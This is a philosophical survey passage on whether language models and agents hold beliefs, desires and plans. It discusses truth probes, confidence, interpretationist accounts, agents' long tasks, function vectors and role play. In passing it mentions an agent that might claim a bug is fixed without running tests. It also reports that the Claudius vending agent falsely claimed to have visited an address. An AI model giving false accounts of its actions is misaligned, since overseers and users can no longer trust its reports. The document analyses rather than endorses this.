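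## Do any internal states work as beliefs?

Representing something isn't enough for believing it. People can represent a shop as open when they wonder whether it is, imagine that it is, or read in a novel that it is. Someone who believes the shop is open also takes this to be true, and will go there if they need milk.

Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske explain this difference by what the state does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) applies the idea to language models by looking for an internal mark of truth. This would be something in the activations that distinguishes claims the model treats as true from those it treats as false, perhaps by degrees, and that the model uses to work out what to write. The "spider" state in the prompt about spinning webs helped produce the right answer, but it stands for an animal and doesn't mark any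 claim as true. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that belief might require such a mark, and leave open whether models have one.

We don't need to find such a mark in people's brains to know what they believe, because we can go by what they say and do. We can even pay them to be honest. Suppose we ask someone for the probability *x* that it will rain, and pay 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it does and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. If their real degree of belief is *p*, they can expect to receive

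1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)²

dollars, which is highest when *x* equals *p*. With a real degree of belief of 0.7, an honest answer is worth 79 cents on average, while claiming to be certain is worth only 70. A language model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model, where researchers can read and edit every number.

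### Four standards for a belief

They propose four standards for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state should mostly be right about settled questions that the model's training should have equipped it to answer. A state that responded to how formal a sentence sounds would fail, because false sentences can sound just as formal as true ones.
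- Coherence: the state's verdicts should fit together. It would fail if it marked both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, or if it treated "The cup is to the right of the dog" differently from "The dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects. A state that marked true claims about the sizes of numbers, but not about the locations of cities, would fail.
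- Use: the model should rely on the state as a believer relies on a belief. A state could meet the other standards perfectly and fail this one if nothing later in the model depended on it.

Requiring accuracy seems odd at first, since someone brought up on lies still has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, but decided that this would be too hard to test. They also want beliefs to help explain why models succeed, and true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones. Accuracy is therefore a good way to find beliefs, but not a condition that every believer must meet.

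Uniformity has a similar status. A model might keep track of truths about numbers in one way and truths about cities in another. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though we couldn't read them all from a single internal state. Failing uniformity is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing use.

Use is the hardest of the four to test, because how a belief affects behavior depends on what the believer is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would write very different things.

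### The search for a mark of truth

The first attempts each relied on one standard. Burns and colleagues (2022) used coherence, searching for a direction in the activations along which the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to one. This method doesn't require anyone to know which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for example, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. However, properties other than truth can behave this way. If most people accept a claim, they usually reject its denial, so the method might find a direction that tracks popular opinion instead.

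Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on statements with known answers, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes were accurate on new statements of the same kind. But Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained no negations. When they added some to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60%, even after training on other negated sentences. A probe that gave the same answer with or without the word "not" would do about this well. If it was right about 80% of plain statements, it would be right about 20% of their negations, or 50% of an even mixture. Burns and colleagues' method also failed on sentences with negations.

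Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that would work for a wider range of statements. They found a candidate by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. To test whether it affected a model's judgements, they asked the model whether a statement was true, changed its activations along this direction and measured the probabilities of "True" and "False". Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that sufficiently large models in this study had a clear linear structure for truth, and that changing it could reverse how the models treated a statement.

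This is evidence of use, but only in a narrow task. A person who believes that a shop is shut will label the statement "the shop is open" false, and will also go somewhere else for milk. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction of truth could differ between plain and negated statements, even when both were about cities, which counts against uniformity.

To explain this, Bürger and colleagues proposed that models have two directions related to truth, a general one and one that depends on whether the statement is negated. In a simplified version, let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one.

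| Statement | *t* | *n* | *t* × *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the activations contain *t***g** + *t n***p**, where **g** is the general direction and **p** is the other one, at right angles to it. For plain statements, *t* and *t* × *n* are always equal, so a probe trained only on these will learn the combined direction **g** + **p**. For negated statements, the difference between true and false lies along **g** − **p** instead. The probe's reading of that difference is proportional to

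(**g** + **p**) · (**g** − **p**) = |**g**|² − |**p**|²

If the two directions are equally strong, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If **p** is stronger, the probe will be wrong more often than right. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can learn **g** alone, which may explain why Friedman and Duede report that the general direction works for new statements and topics.

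Friedman and Duede find it strange that a mind would have a direction for truth that it rarely used. But the last column of the table, which gives the truth of the statement with "not" removed, suggests what the second direction might be for. Working out whether Paris is in Spain helps in judging "Paris is not in Spain", so representing the truth of both statements would be useful to a model that evaluates a sentence in steps. Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes work better in later layers for more complex sentences fits this explanation, although neither result proves it.

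### How far do newer probes get?

Negation isn't the only thing that can mislead a probe. A probe that judges a model's own answers can learn, for example, that correct answers tend to be shorter. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, designed an experiment that removes such clues. They had three small models, with 2 to 3 billion weights each, answer trivia questions, and then added the word "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe had to detect whether the added word was appropriate, meaning "True" after a correct answer or "False" after a wrong one. Because they used all four combinations equally often, the probe could not tell from the answer or the added word alone whether the word was appropriate.

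Each probe's score was how often it gave a randomly chosen appropriate example a higher reading than a randomly chosen inappropriate one, so guessing would score 0.5. On new questions from the same collection, the three models' probes scored between 0.69 and 0.76. Without further training, the probes scored between 0.68 and 0.74 on a second collection and between 0.57 and 0.68 on a third, which covered more obscure subjects.

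These results are all better than chance but far below the accuracy we would want from a lie detector. Still, the controls helped outside the original collection. In Gemma-2-2b, a conventional probe scored 0.77 on that collection and the controlled probe scored 0.76, but on the other two collections the conventional probe fell to 0.65 and 0.54, while the controlled probe scored 0.74 and 0.65. Part of what conventional probes had learned was apparently specific to the questions used to train them.

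Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models have an internal signal of correctness that carries over to new questions. The evidence that this signal is uniform is weaker. In five of the six tests on new collections, small neural networks read it better than any linear probe did, so a single direction seems to miss some of it. The probes had also learned to read activations at an added "True" or "False". When Bhandari and colleagues applied them to the end of the answer instead, without the added word, they worked well only in Gemma. Conventional probes could still find information about correctness there in the other two models, so those models seem to carry it in different forms at the two positions. In this respect, their signals seem unlike a person's belief that Jane Austen wrote *Emma*, which doesn't depend on someone asking whether it is true.

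Small models may also be unrepresentative, because Marks and Tegmark found clearer structure in large ones. Negation isn't always a problem either, since Laubrock's probes worked well on statements with "not", although several base models didn't use the information the probes found in their answers. None of these studies has found a single state that clearly meets all four standards.

### Do models act on their confidence?

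Beliefs come in degrees, and a believer who is unsure should behave differently from one who is certain. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting ignorance, the steering worked well on uncertain errors, where a model's wrong answers were inconsistent. It made models decline to answer only 2–5 percentage points more often on confident errors, where a model never answered correctly and gave the same wrong answer at least four times out of five when asked repeatedly.

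The experimenters' push seems to combine with something that reflects how settled an answer is. This doesn't establish that the models held some opinions more firmly than others, because an answer that a model already gives a very high probability might be harder to change by any means, whatever the model takes to be true. The result also doesn't show that a model uses its own confidence to decide whether to answer, since the push came from the experimenters.

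That confidence is hard to measure. Millière and Buckner describe three objections by Keeling and Street to ways of measuring it. If we ask a model how confident it is, the number it gives depends partly on the random choice of tokens. If we count how often it repeats an answer, the count depends on how much randomness the user has allowed. If we use the model's token probabilities, we still need a way to infer its confidence in a claim from the probability of the words that express it. For example, a model playing a flat-earther may give "flat" a probability of 0.99 without having any confidence that the Earth is flat.

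The second objection doesn't undermine Sadeghi and Becker's comparison between the two groups of errors, because they allowed the same randomness for both. The third is a problem for the whole search for beliefs. Yu and colleagues found that some supposed directions for correctness track which answer a model gives a higher probability. Such a state could be close to a belief, since beliefs follow what the believer takes to be true, even when it's false. Or it could reflect only what the model is about to write. To tell these apart, we could look at cases where the task calls for a model to write something false, such as role-play.

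### Believing or only accepting?

A surgeon may be fairly sure that a patient isn't allergic to a drug, but still plan the operation as if the patient were, because a mistake would be dangerous. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's terms, the surgeon accepts that the patient is allergic without believing it. Acceptance can vary with the stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same when only the stakes change.

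Friedman and Duede argue that current probes can't tell these states apart. A claim that a model merely accepts could also be true, fit with other claims, appear in many subjects and guide what the model writes, so the four standards don't exclude it. Beliefs may also be fragmented, so that a person has them in some situations but not others. For example, someone may say correctly that a street has become one-way, yet turn into it the wrong way every morning. They argue that in both cases we have to see how a system behaves across many contexts before we can say what it believes.

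They support this with a comparison to neuroscience. Some fish sense objects in the dark through distortions in their own electric fields. Researchers first studied these fish's brains by applying electrical signals to the whole body. After observing how the fish hunt, the researchers realised that signals from prey are much more local, while signals across the whole body come from other fish. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

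Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about studying models' internals. They think representationalists have an easier task than interpretationists, because we have limited evidence from models' behaviour but "perfect internal access" to them. Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect access might be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what a model desires, and their argument about acceptance extends the point to belief.

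Friedman and Duede are right that calling researchers' access to a model's internals "perfect" overstates it. Researchers can read every activation but often can't tell what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the access more carefully as "low-level" and say that the models' overall methods remain opaque. Goldstein and Levinstein's point about limited behaviour is also weaker than it was, because agents now do long and varied tasks.

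But behaviour alone can't separate belief from acceptance either. Suppose a model that has read that a certain mushroom is edible repeats this in a quiz, but answers much more cautiously when someone is about to eat one. The model may have become less confident, or just more careful. If researchers have found a state that seems to mark the claim as true, they can check whether it changes between the two prompts. A belief should stay the same, because the evidence hasn't changed. It should weaken if the model then reads that the mushroom has poisoned several people, even in another quiz where nothing is at stake.

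This test uses Friedman and Duede's own distinction, and it requires both varying the context and examining the activations. They are open to work on models' internals but want its hypotheses to come from behaviour. That order seems sensible, since nobody would think to vary the stakes without first knowing how believers behave when the stakes change.

### Can a model change its mind?

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that we have a belief only if we can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. As Goldstein and Levinstein present it, the argument has two premises. We have a belief only if we ought to revise it when we meet such evidence, and we ought to do something only if we can. A language model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, so the model may seem unable to revise anything.

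Not everyone will accept the premises. A person with a fixed delusion appears to believe something that no evidence will change. Helton's principle implies that either they could revise it or they don't believe it.

Goldstein and Levinstein accept the premises for the sake of argument but reply that models learn within a conversation. For example, a model is better at giving Marie Curie's nationality after it has seen examples of other people's nationalities. They also cite Xie and colleagues, who compared GPT-2 with an ideal reasoner that infers what a few examples have in common, and found that both improved in much the same way when given more examples. The model loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, but people also forget things they have learned.

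The Marie Curie example shows that a model can adapt, but it isn't a case of belief change. Other people's nationalities aren't evidence about Curie's, and giving them as examples mainly shows the model what sort of answer the user wants. A correction is a better case. If we show a model a news report that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, it can answer later questions accordingly. But it could do the same if we asked it to write a story set in a Poland whose capital is Kraków. There it would only be accepting the claim for the sake of the story, so a changed answer isn't enough to show that a belief has changed.

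A believer should also respond to how good the evidence is. On the standard view that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, someone who learns *E* should change their degree of belief in *A* to

*P*₁(*A*) = *P*₀(*A* | *E*)

which is the probability they previously gave *A* on the supposition that *E* was true. A model that revised its beliefs in this way would move a long way after reading an official announcement and hardly at all after reading an anonymous joke. Herrmann and Levinstein don't make this a fifth standard, partly because researchers don't yet have good ways to compare a model's beliefs over time.

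Even if models pass such a test, Goldstein and Levinstein's reply supports attributing only some beliefs to them. Learning in a conversation changes activations, so it could show that a model has occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. But the information stored in the weights doesn't change, so the model will start the next conversation with Warsaw as the capital again. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that on Helton's principle these stored representations might not be beliefs, though they could still guide what the model infers and does.

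That is a large concession, because most of what a person believes is stored. It also implies, strangely, that the model's occurrent belief that Warsaw is the capital comes from a stored state that isn't a belief. Developers can revise the stored state by retraining the model, but then the developers, not the model, are responding to the evidence.

### Must a thinker be rational?

Another argument would rule out belief in language models by ruling out thought. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT, if it thought at all, would not be. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out the argument as follows:

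- If language models think, they are rational.
- If language models think, they are not rational.
- So language models do not think.

Being rational here means usually making correct inferences, where the beliefs a thinker starts from support the conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang allow for the many mistakes people make, but they think a model would do much worse because all its evidence would be about words. It would infer that Paris is the capital of France from a belief that "Paris" often follows "The capital of France is". The first belief doesn't support the second, because it is about a word rather than a city.

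Gottlieb and colleagues reject the premise that thinkers must be rational. They argue that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that making inferences is a way of thinking. A maths teacher who marks a student's reasoning as wrong doesn't conclude that the student wasn't reasoning. So if models really were irrational, they would be thinkers.

This is convincing for single mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang have in mind a system that never responds correctly to its evidence. It is much less clear why we should say that such a system infers badly rather than not at all. Donald Davidson held that we can't make sense of someone's beliefs unless we take most of them to be true and coherent, which gives the premise some independent support.

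The premise that models would be irrational is easier to attack, because it assumes that their evidence is only about words. If a model's "spider" state is about spiders, then moving from "spider" to "eight legs" is a good inference. If the state is only about text, the model might still make good inferences about text. Stoljar and Zhang consider this possibility and think it does little to support the claim that models think, but such a model would still be thinking, if only about text. The argument therefore depends on what a model's states are about, which it can't settle.

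Gottlieb and colleagues claim instead that models, if they have thoughts at all, move between them only by association. Thinking of salt makes us think of pepper, but the existence of salt is no reason to believe that pepper exists, so the step from one thought to the other is neither rational nor irrational. They propose to tell inferences from associations by whether new evidence can change them, as it can only with inferences. We might weaken the link between salt and pepper by repeatedly pairing salt with something else, but not by arguing against it.

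Some evidence in Millière and Buckner's survey supports the opposite conclusion. A small network trained on simple programs learned to follow chains such as *a* = 7, *b* = *a*, *c* = *b* to the right value, using a mechanism that didn't depend on which variables or values appeared. Language models can also form a general circuit for judging whether a conclusion follows from two premises, although what they have learned about the world can override it. Similarly, people often accept a bad argument if they find its conclusion believable.

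Gottlieb and colleagues would probably answer that these are inferences by parts of a model, not by the model itself. Our visual systems infer distance from the light that reaches the eye, but we don't infer how far away a cup is when we see it. This answer requires a way to separate what a model does from what its parts do, and there is no obvious way to do this for a language model.

Gottlieb and colleagues' own test may be more useful, and it is close to the one Helton's principle requires. If a model gives up a conclusion because someone has shown that the evidence for it was poor, but keeps it when the objection is weak, then association looks like the wrong explanation. If the model gives way to whatever is in the last message, association may be enough to explain its behavior. Gottlieb and colleagues would then have described a system that thinks but, on Helton's principle, has no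 beliefs.

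## Do models and agents act on goals and plans?

Beliefs don't lead to action without desires. Researchers could search a model's activations for desires, as they have searched for beliefs, but interpretationist philosophers start from what a system does.

### Beliefs and desires as a package

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best-known interpretationists. On their view, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, however it works inside. Goldstein and Levinstein describe desires as the goals that the system's actions promote, and beliefs as the views that must be true for its actions to promote those goals. Stalnaker's definitions connect the two in the same way, so we can't work out what a system wants without working out what it believes.

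Suppose Mina walks to the library every Saturday. Perhaps she wants to read and believes the library is open, or perhaps she wants to see a friend and believes the friend works there. Either way, the walk would get her what she wants if her belief were true, so we can't tell from the walk alone which explanation is right. If the library closes for repairs and Mina goes to her friend's house instead, she was probably going to see the friend, whereas if she goes to a bookshop, she was probably going to read. Interpretationists therefore need to see how a system behaves when circumstances change, which is also how we would test whether an action disposition is robust.

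On Dennett's version of the view, a system really has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts a lot of its behaviour and no other practical method does as well. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains that we can predict a system's behaviour from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or from what it would be rational to do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance. It lets us predict that a thirsty animal will head for a pool it can see, though not how fast or by which path. We should attribute only the beliefs and desires that the predictions require. For example, a thermostat can't tell a room from anything else, so it doesn't believe that the room is too hot.

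Frankish tested whether attributing beliefs to GPT-3.5 helps predict its answers by asking it where the novelist Balzac got married. It named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that the bride was in Berdychiv too, and that Sally, who wants to see the town where Balzac married, should go there. Anyone who attributed to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv could have predicted the gist of all these answers. In another trial, though, the model answered "Paris", so attributing that belief would have predicted its answers in that conversation poorly.

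### Can producing text count as acting?

A language model by itself only produces text. It can't fetch an umbrella or walk to a library, so its actions may seem too limited to reveal a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the problem of affordances.

They reply that some language models do control bodies. Google's PaLM-E linked a language model to a robot arm, which could pick out a bag of crisps from other objects on a counter. This answers the objection only for models that control robots. Their other reply, which also covers chat models, is that people now do a great deal in text, and a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. That seems right, so writing can be a way of pursuing a goal. But a printer also produces text without having a goal, so we still need evidence that a model is pursuing one when it writes.

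Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence from economic games. In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), Mei and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3 and GPT-4, play games including the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. When the models played both roles in turn, the GPT-3 version tended to offer more as proposer if it had already been the responder, while the GPT-4 version's offer stayed the same. But the GPT-4 version tended to ask for less as responder if it had already been the proposer.

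Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that the models can use game theory to deal with other agents. The results don't establish that, because several combinations of belief and desire would explain them. A proposer with £100 to split who offers *x* can expect to keep

(100 − *x*) · *P*(accept | *x*)

pounds. If responders accept £20 with probability 0.3 and £40 with probability 0.9, the offers are worth £24 and £54 to the proposer, so a purely selfish player should offer £40. A player who cares about fairness might offer £40 too. So might a model with neither motive, if generous offers are simply more common in texts that have already discussed an offer from the responder's side. We could separate selfishness from fairness by announcing that the responder must accept any offer. A selfish proposer should then offer nothing, while a fair one should still share the money.

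*Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 195 people each played two ten-round games against GPT-4. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The other was the battle of the sexes, in which the players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. Some people played against the ordinary GPT-4, and others against a version asked to predict the person's move before choosing its own. The researchers chose this method because it had very reliably changed the model's play in earlier tests. A prediction about the other player therefore seems to affect what GPT-4 does, as a belief should. But the researchers had to ask for the prediction, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 would otherwise consider the other player's next move.

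### Does a chat model want only to chat?

Frankish accepts that chat models have a great many beliefs but argues that they have only one basic desire, which is to play what Frankish calls the chat game. The player receives text and has to produce replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation, which means informative, truthful, relevant and clear, unless the user changes the rules by asking for a story, for example. Any other desires the model has serve this one. People inform, warn and persuade each other because they need other people. A language model doesn't have to keep itself alive or reproduce, so Frankish sees no reason to think it wants to inform or warn anyone. Frankish calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means to do with wanting.

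The point about needs is weak, because Frankish also says that a chess computer wants to play chess, and a chess computer has no more needs than a language model does. Parsimony does support the chat game, because attributing a desire to play it predicts a chat model's replies as well as attributing a desire to help would, and assumes less.

We could say the same about people if we saw only what they wrote. Frankish's answer is that people's words fit into a much larger pattern of behaviour, which we can't predict without attributing many more desires. That was a fair contrast with the chatbots of the time, but agents now do things that aren't moves in the chat game, such as editing files, running programs and searching the web. If an agent reports that it has fixed a bug, we can check whether it ran the tests first. A system that wanted only to say cooperative things would have no reason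 to run them, because it could just say that the bug was fixed. Frankish's standard therefore supports attributing more desires to some agents than to chatbots, or at least a different basic desire, such as getting the task done.

### Agents on long tasks

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of the task. When interpretationists ask what an agent wants, they are asking about this combination, since neither part could produce the behaviour alone.

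Goldstein and Levinstein consider coding agents much better evidence than the games. These agents break a large objective into smaller ones, change code in several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. The tasks agents can finish have also been getting longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reports that the length of task the leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

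Long tasks matter because mistakes accumulate. If a task has 100 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of cases. At 95% per step, it will succeed in only 0.6%. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and then repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes will succeed about 61% of the time. So an agent that completes many long tasks either makes very few mistakes or notices them and changes course. Changing course to reach the same end is what we would expect from a robust disposition.

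We can't tell from success rates alone which of these happened, and success rates measure ability more directly than desire. An agent can fail while trying hard or succeed by following a routine that happens to suit the task. A better test would be to block the agent's usual method halfway through, for instance by removing a tool, and check whether it finds another way to the same result.

Friedman and Duede draw on Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's work on language agents for three conditions that a desire must meet. It must have content that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy, it must have effects, and it must mostly behave as desires do on the common-sense view, which includes fitting Stalnaker's definition.

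An agent's written plan may meet these conditions. Coding agents often write a list of steps and then follow it. The item "make the login page load in under a second" has a clear condition for success, and the harness can keep putting it back into the prompt, where it can affect what the model does next. Experimenters could test whether the list guides the agent's work by secretly changing "login page" to "search page". If it does, the agent should switch to the search page and choose sensible ways of speeding it up, whereas carrying on with the login page would suggest that the list has little effect. Friedman and Duede warn that models' descriptions of what they are doing are often misleading, so we shouldn't assume that a plan has any effect just because an agent wrote it.

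### Goals from outside and sessions that start blank

Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate to attribute desires to agents partly because users set the agents' goals. They describe the desires we might attribute as "parasitic on explicit instructions". In late 2026, agents still mostly work on tasks people give them. But an employee who prepares a report because a manager asked for it still wants to finish it, and people don't choose their initial desires for food or company. Stalnaker defines desire in terms of what a system is disposed to do, regardless of how it acquired that disposition.

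Instructions also leave a lot out. A user who asks an agent to make a shop's website faster probably won't add that customers must still be able to pay. If the agent checks the payment page after each change, it is pursuing a goal that is not in the prompt and must come from training. External goals would be a more serious problem if an agent could do only what its instructions spelled out. How an agent handles what is left out is therefore better evidence of whether it has goals of its own than how it follows explicit instructions.

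Goldstein and Levinstein's other reservation is that an agent never builds up a lasting set of beliefs, because each session begins with no memory of earlier ones. This is no longer true of all agents. Van Duijn and colleagues describe several ways to give agents memory, including further training, compressing a long history to fit in the prompt, and explicitly managing stored memories. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) notes that a system with memory can retain what it learns from a user for as long as that user's account exists.

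An agent without memory between sessions could still have desires. A person with severe amnesia can want a cup of tea, put the kettle on and look for a clean mug, even though they will have forgotten it all by the evening. Lack of memory limits how long a desire can last and how much a system can learn about satisfying it. But a model's weights are the same in each session, so a tendency it acquired in training, such as checking its work, can appear in every session without the model remembering any of them. Whether it does is a question about stability, as are Goldstein and Levinstein's worries about role play and sensitivity to prompts.

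### Planning a rhyme

Looking inside a model can show whether it has settled on an outcome before it acts. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's work on circuit tracing. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before it began the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they activated a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended with "green" and no longer rhymed.

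So a state that occurred before the line began affected both its last word and the words leading up to it. That is a plan in at least a minimal sense, since the model arranged the means to suit an end. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, which Friedman and Duede describe in detail, Williams asks whether states like this are intentions. The paper examines output features, such as the one for "rabbit", which directly affect the probabilities of particular tokens, and function vectors, which represent a task.

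Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, discovered these vectors by giving models examples of a task. Suppose a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then gives "fast". A small number of attention heads, which are the separate units of the attention mechanism, carry the information that the task is to give opposites. To extract it, researchers average each relevant head's output over many such prompts and add up the averages:

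**v** = **ā**₁ + **ā**₂ + … + **ā**ₖ

When researchers add **v** to the activations for a new prompt with no examples, the model tends to do the task. Todd and colleagues found that this works even in ordinary text, and that adding two function vectors together can sometimes make a model do a more complex task that combines the two vectors' tasks.

Williams compares both kinds of state with five marks of intention, which come largely from Michael Bratman's work.

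| Mark | What it requires | Williams's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The state's function is to make the world fit its content | Plausibly met |
| Distance in time | It can concern something that happens later | Met for at least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstraction | More than one outcome could fulfil it | Met |
| Commitment | It is stable, fits with other intentions and closes the question of what to do | Not met as it is in people |
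| Planning | It works together with other intentions in larger plans | Met only in part |

The model doesn't commit to a plan, because the alternatives stay active. After it has apparently chosen "hat" as its rhyme, "cat" may still influence how it writes the line. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep alternatives open. Someone who plans to eat at a popular restaurant may pick one near several others in case it is full. The fallback affects how they carry out the plan, but they have still decided where to eat. This is a good reply, but it works only if the model has decided on "hat" and "cat" is just a fallback. If the model represents both words equally strongly until the end of the line, it hasn't decided on either. Researchers could distinguish these cases by slightly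 weakening the model's representation of "hat" after the line has begun. A model that has decided on "hat" should still end the line with it, and switch to "cat" only when "hat" is no longer available.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) raises doubts about how abstract function vectors are. The researchers extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, which means they had almost nothing in common. A person who intends to give the opposite of "fast" has the same intention whether they write "slow" or tick a box next to it. Function vectors seem less like that intention and more like instructions for doing a task in a particular format. The researchers also found "concept vectors", which are more stable across formats.

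A state can also guide what a model writes without representing the model's own goal. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that models infer the goals of a text's likely author and use them to continue the text. If the text is a letter from a jealous rival, the model may represent the rival's wish to hurt the reader, and this will affect the next sentence much as the wish would affect a real rival's writing. Someone forging the letter would represent the same wish without sharing it. To find out whose goal a state represents, we would have to test whether it still guides the model after the letter is finished.

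### Starting from what models plainly do

Cappelen and Dever think we can settle whether models have goals and plans without looking inside them. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France. They argue that answering a question involves understanding it, having a view about the answer and aiming to give it, and that these states in turn involve others. They conclude that ChatGPT has a complete set of mental states, including beliefs and desires.

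They also reject a common reason for doubting this, which they call the performance–existence fallacy. Small children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to do things because an imaginary friend told them not to, but nobody concludes from this that they have no minds. Strange mistakes by a model are therefore weak evidence that it has no mind.

The main difficulty is the starting claim that we can observe a model answering. A satnav suggests a route and tells us to turn left, but we don't infer that it wants us to arrive. If "answers" implies having beliefs and aims, a sceptic will deny that we observe this. If it doesn't, the satnav answers too, and the fact that a model answers doesn't show that it has a mind. Cappelen and Dever argue that our descriptions of ChatGPT are neither loose talk nor pretence, but people could mean them literally and still be wrong.

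Their account of desire is more useful for agents. They borrow the view that a system has a desire if it has enough of the features typical of desire. Someone who desires a thing tends to act to bring it about, notice information that bears on it, believe it is good and take pleasure in it. A coding agent clearly does something like the first two, since it works towards passing its tests and responds to error messages about them. It is much less clear that it takes pleasure in passing them. Whether the agent has a desire depends on how many features are enough, and the view doesn't set a threshold.

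Shevlin suggests that we stop looking for a single cut-off and treat models as minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs and desires that resemble ours more in some respects than in others. The beliefs might differ in how well they respond to evidence, how widely the system can use them in reasoning and how much feeling comes with them. A chess computer would score low on all of these because its belief-like states concern only chess. Shevlin also argues that calling a model's behaviour mere role play leaves something unexplained, because an actor who plays an angry character really intends to seem angry. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's manuscript *What does ChatGPT want?* takes an interpretationist approach to a similar question.

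One of Shevlin's examples shows why we shouldn't infer a system's goals from what it says about them. Anthropic put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius managed the accounts badly. It also claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It could do neither, so attributing to it an intention to wear the blazer wouldn't help us predict its behavior. How it stocked and priced the machine is better evidence of what it was trying to do.

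Shevlin develops the graded view mainly for belief, but it suits desire at least as well. An agent repairing a program may pursue its goal very flexibly, but for only an afternoon and without any feeling that we know of. Its flexibility is what matters for predicting what it will do that afternoon, but whether stopping it would harm it may depend more on how long the goal lasts and whether the agent feels anything.

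## Are a model's dispositions stable from one context to the next?

An agent may work flexibly towards a goal in one session, but to find out whether it has a robust disposition, we also need to know what it would have done if the user had worded the request differently or had asked it for poems first. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a slight change to a question can make a language model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as using many means to reach one end. Representationalists face the same difficulty, because a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not under another doesn't function as a belief.

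### Playing a part

Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words like "knows" and "believes" can lead us to see language models as more human-like than they are. A year later, Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of chat models as playing roles. On this account, a model continues a conversation as a certain kind of character would, and the prompt helps determine which character. The beliefs and desires we seem to detect would then belong to the character rather than the model, just as Hamlet's wish for revenge doesn't belong to the actor playing him.

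They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chat model says it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and, when the user gives up, names a violin. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a guitar instead, which fits the earlier answers equally well. Someone who had thought of a violin would say "violin" both times. The model apparently never settled on an object and only gave answers that at least one object would fit.

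Playing a part is compatible with having goals, but we would still need to find something that stays the same when the part changes.

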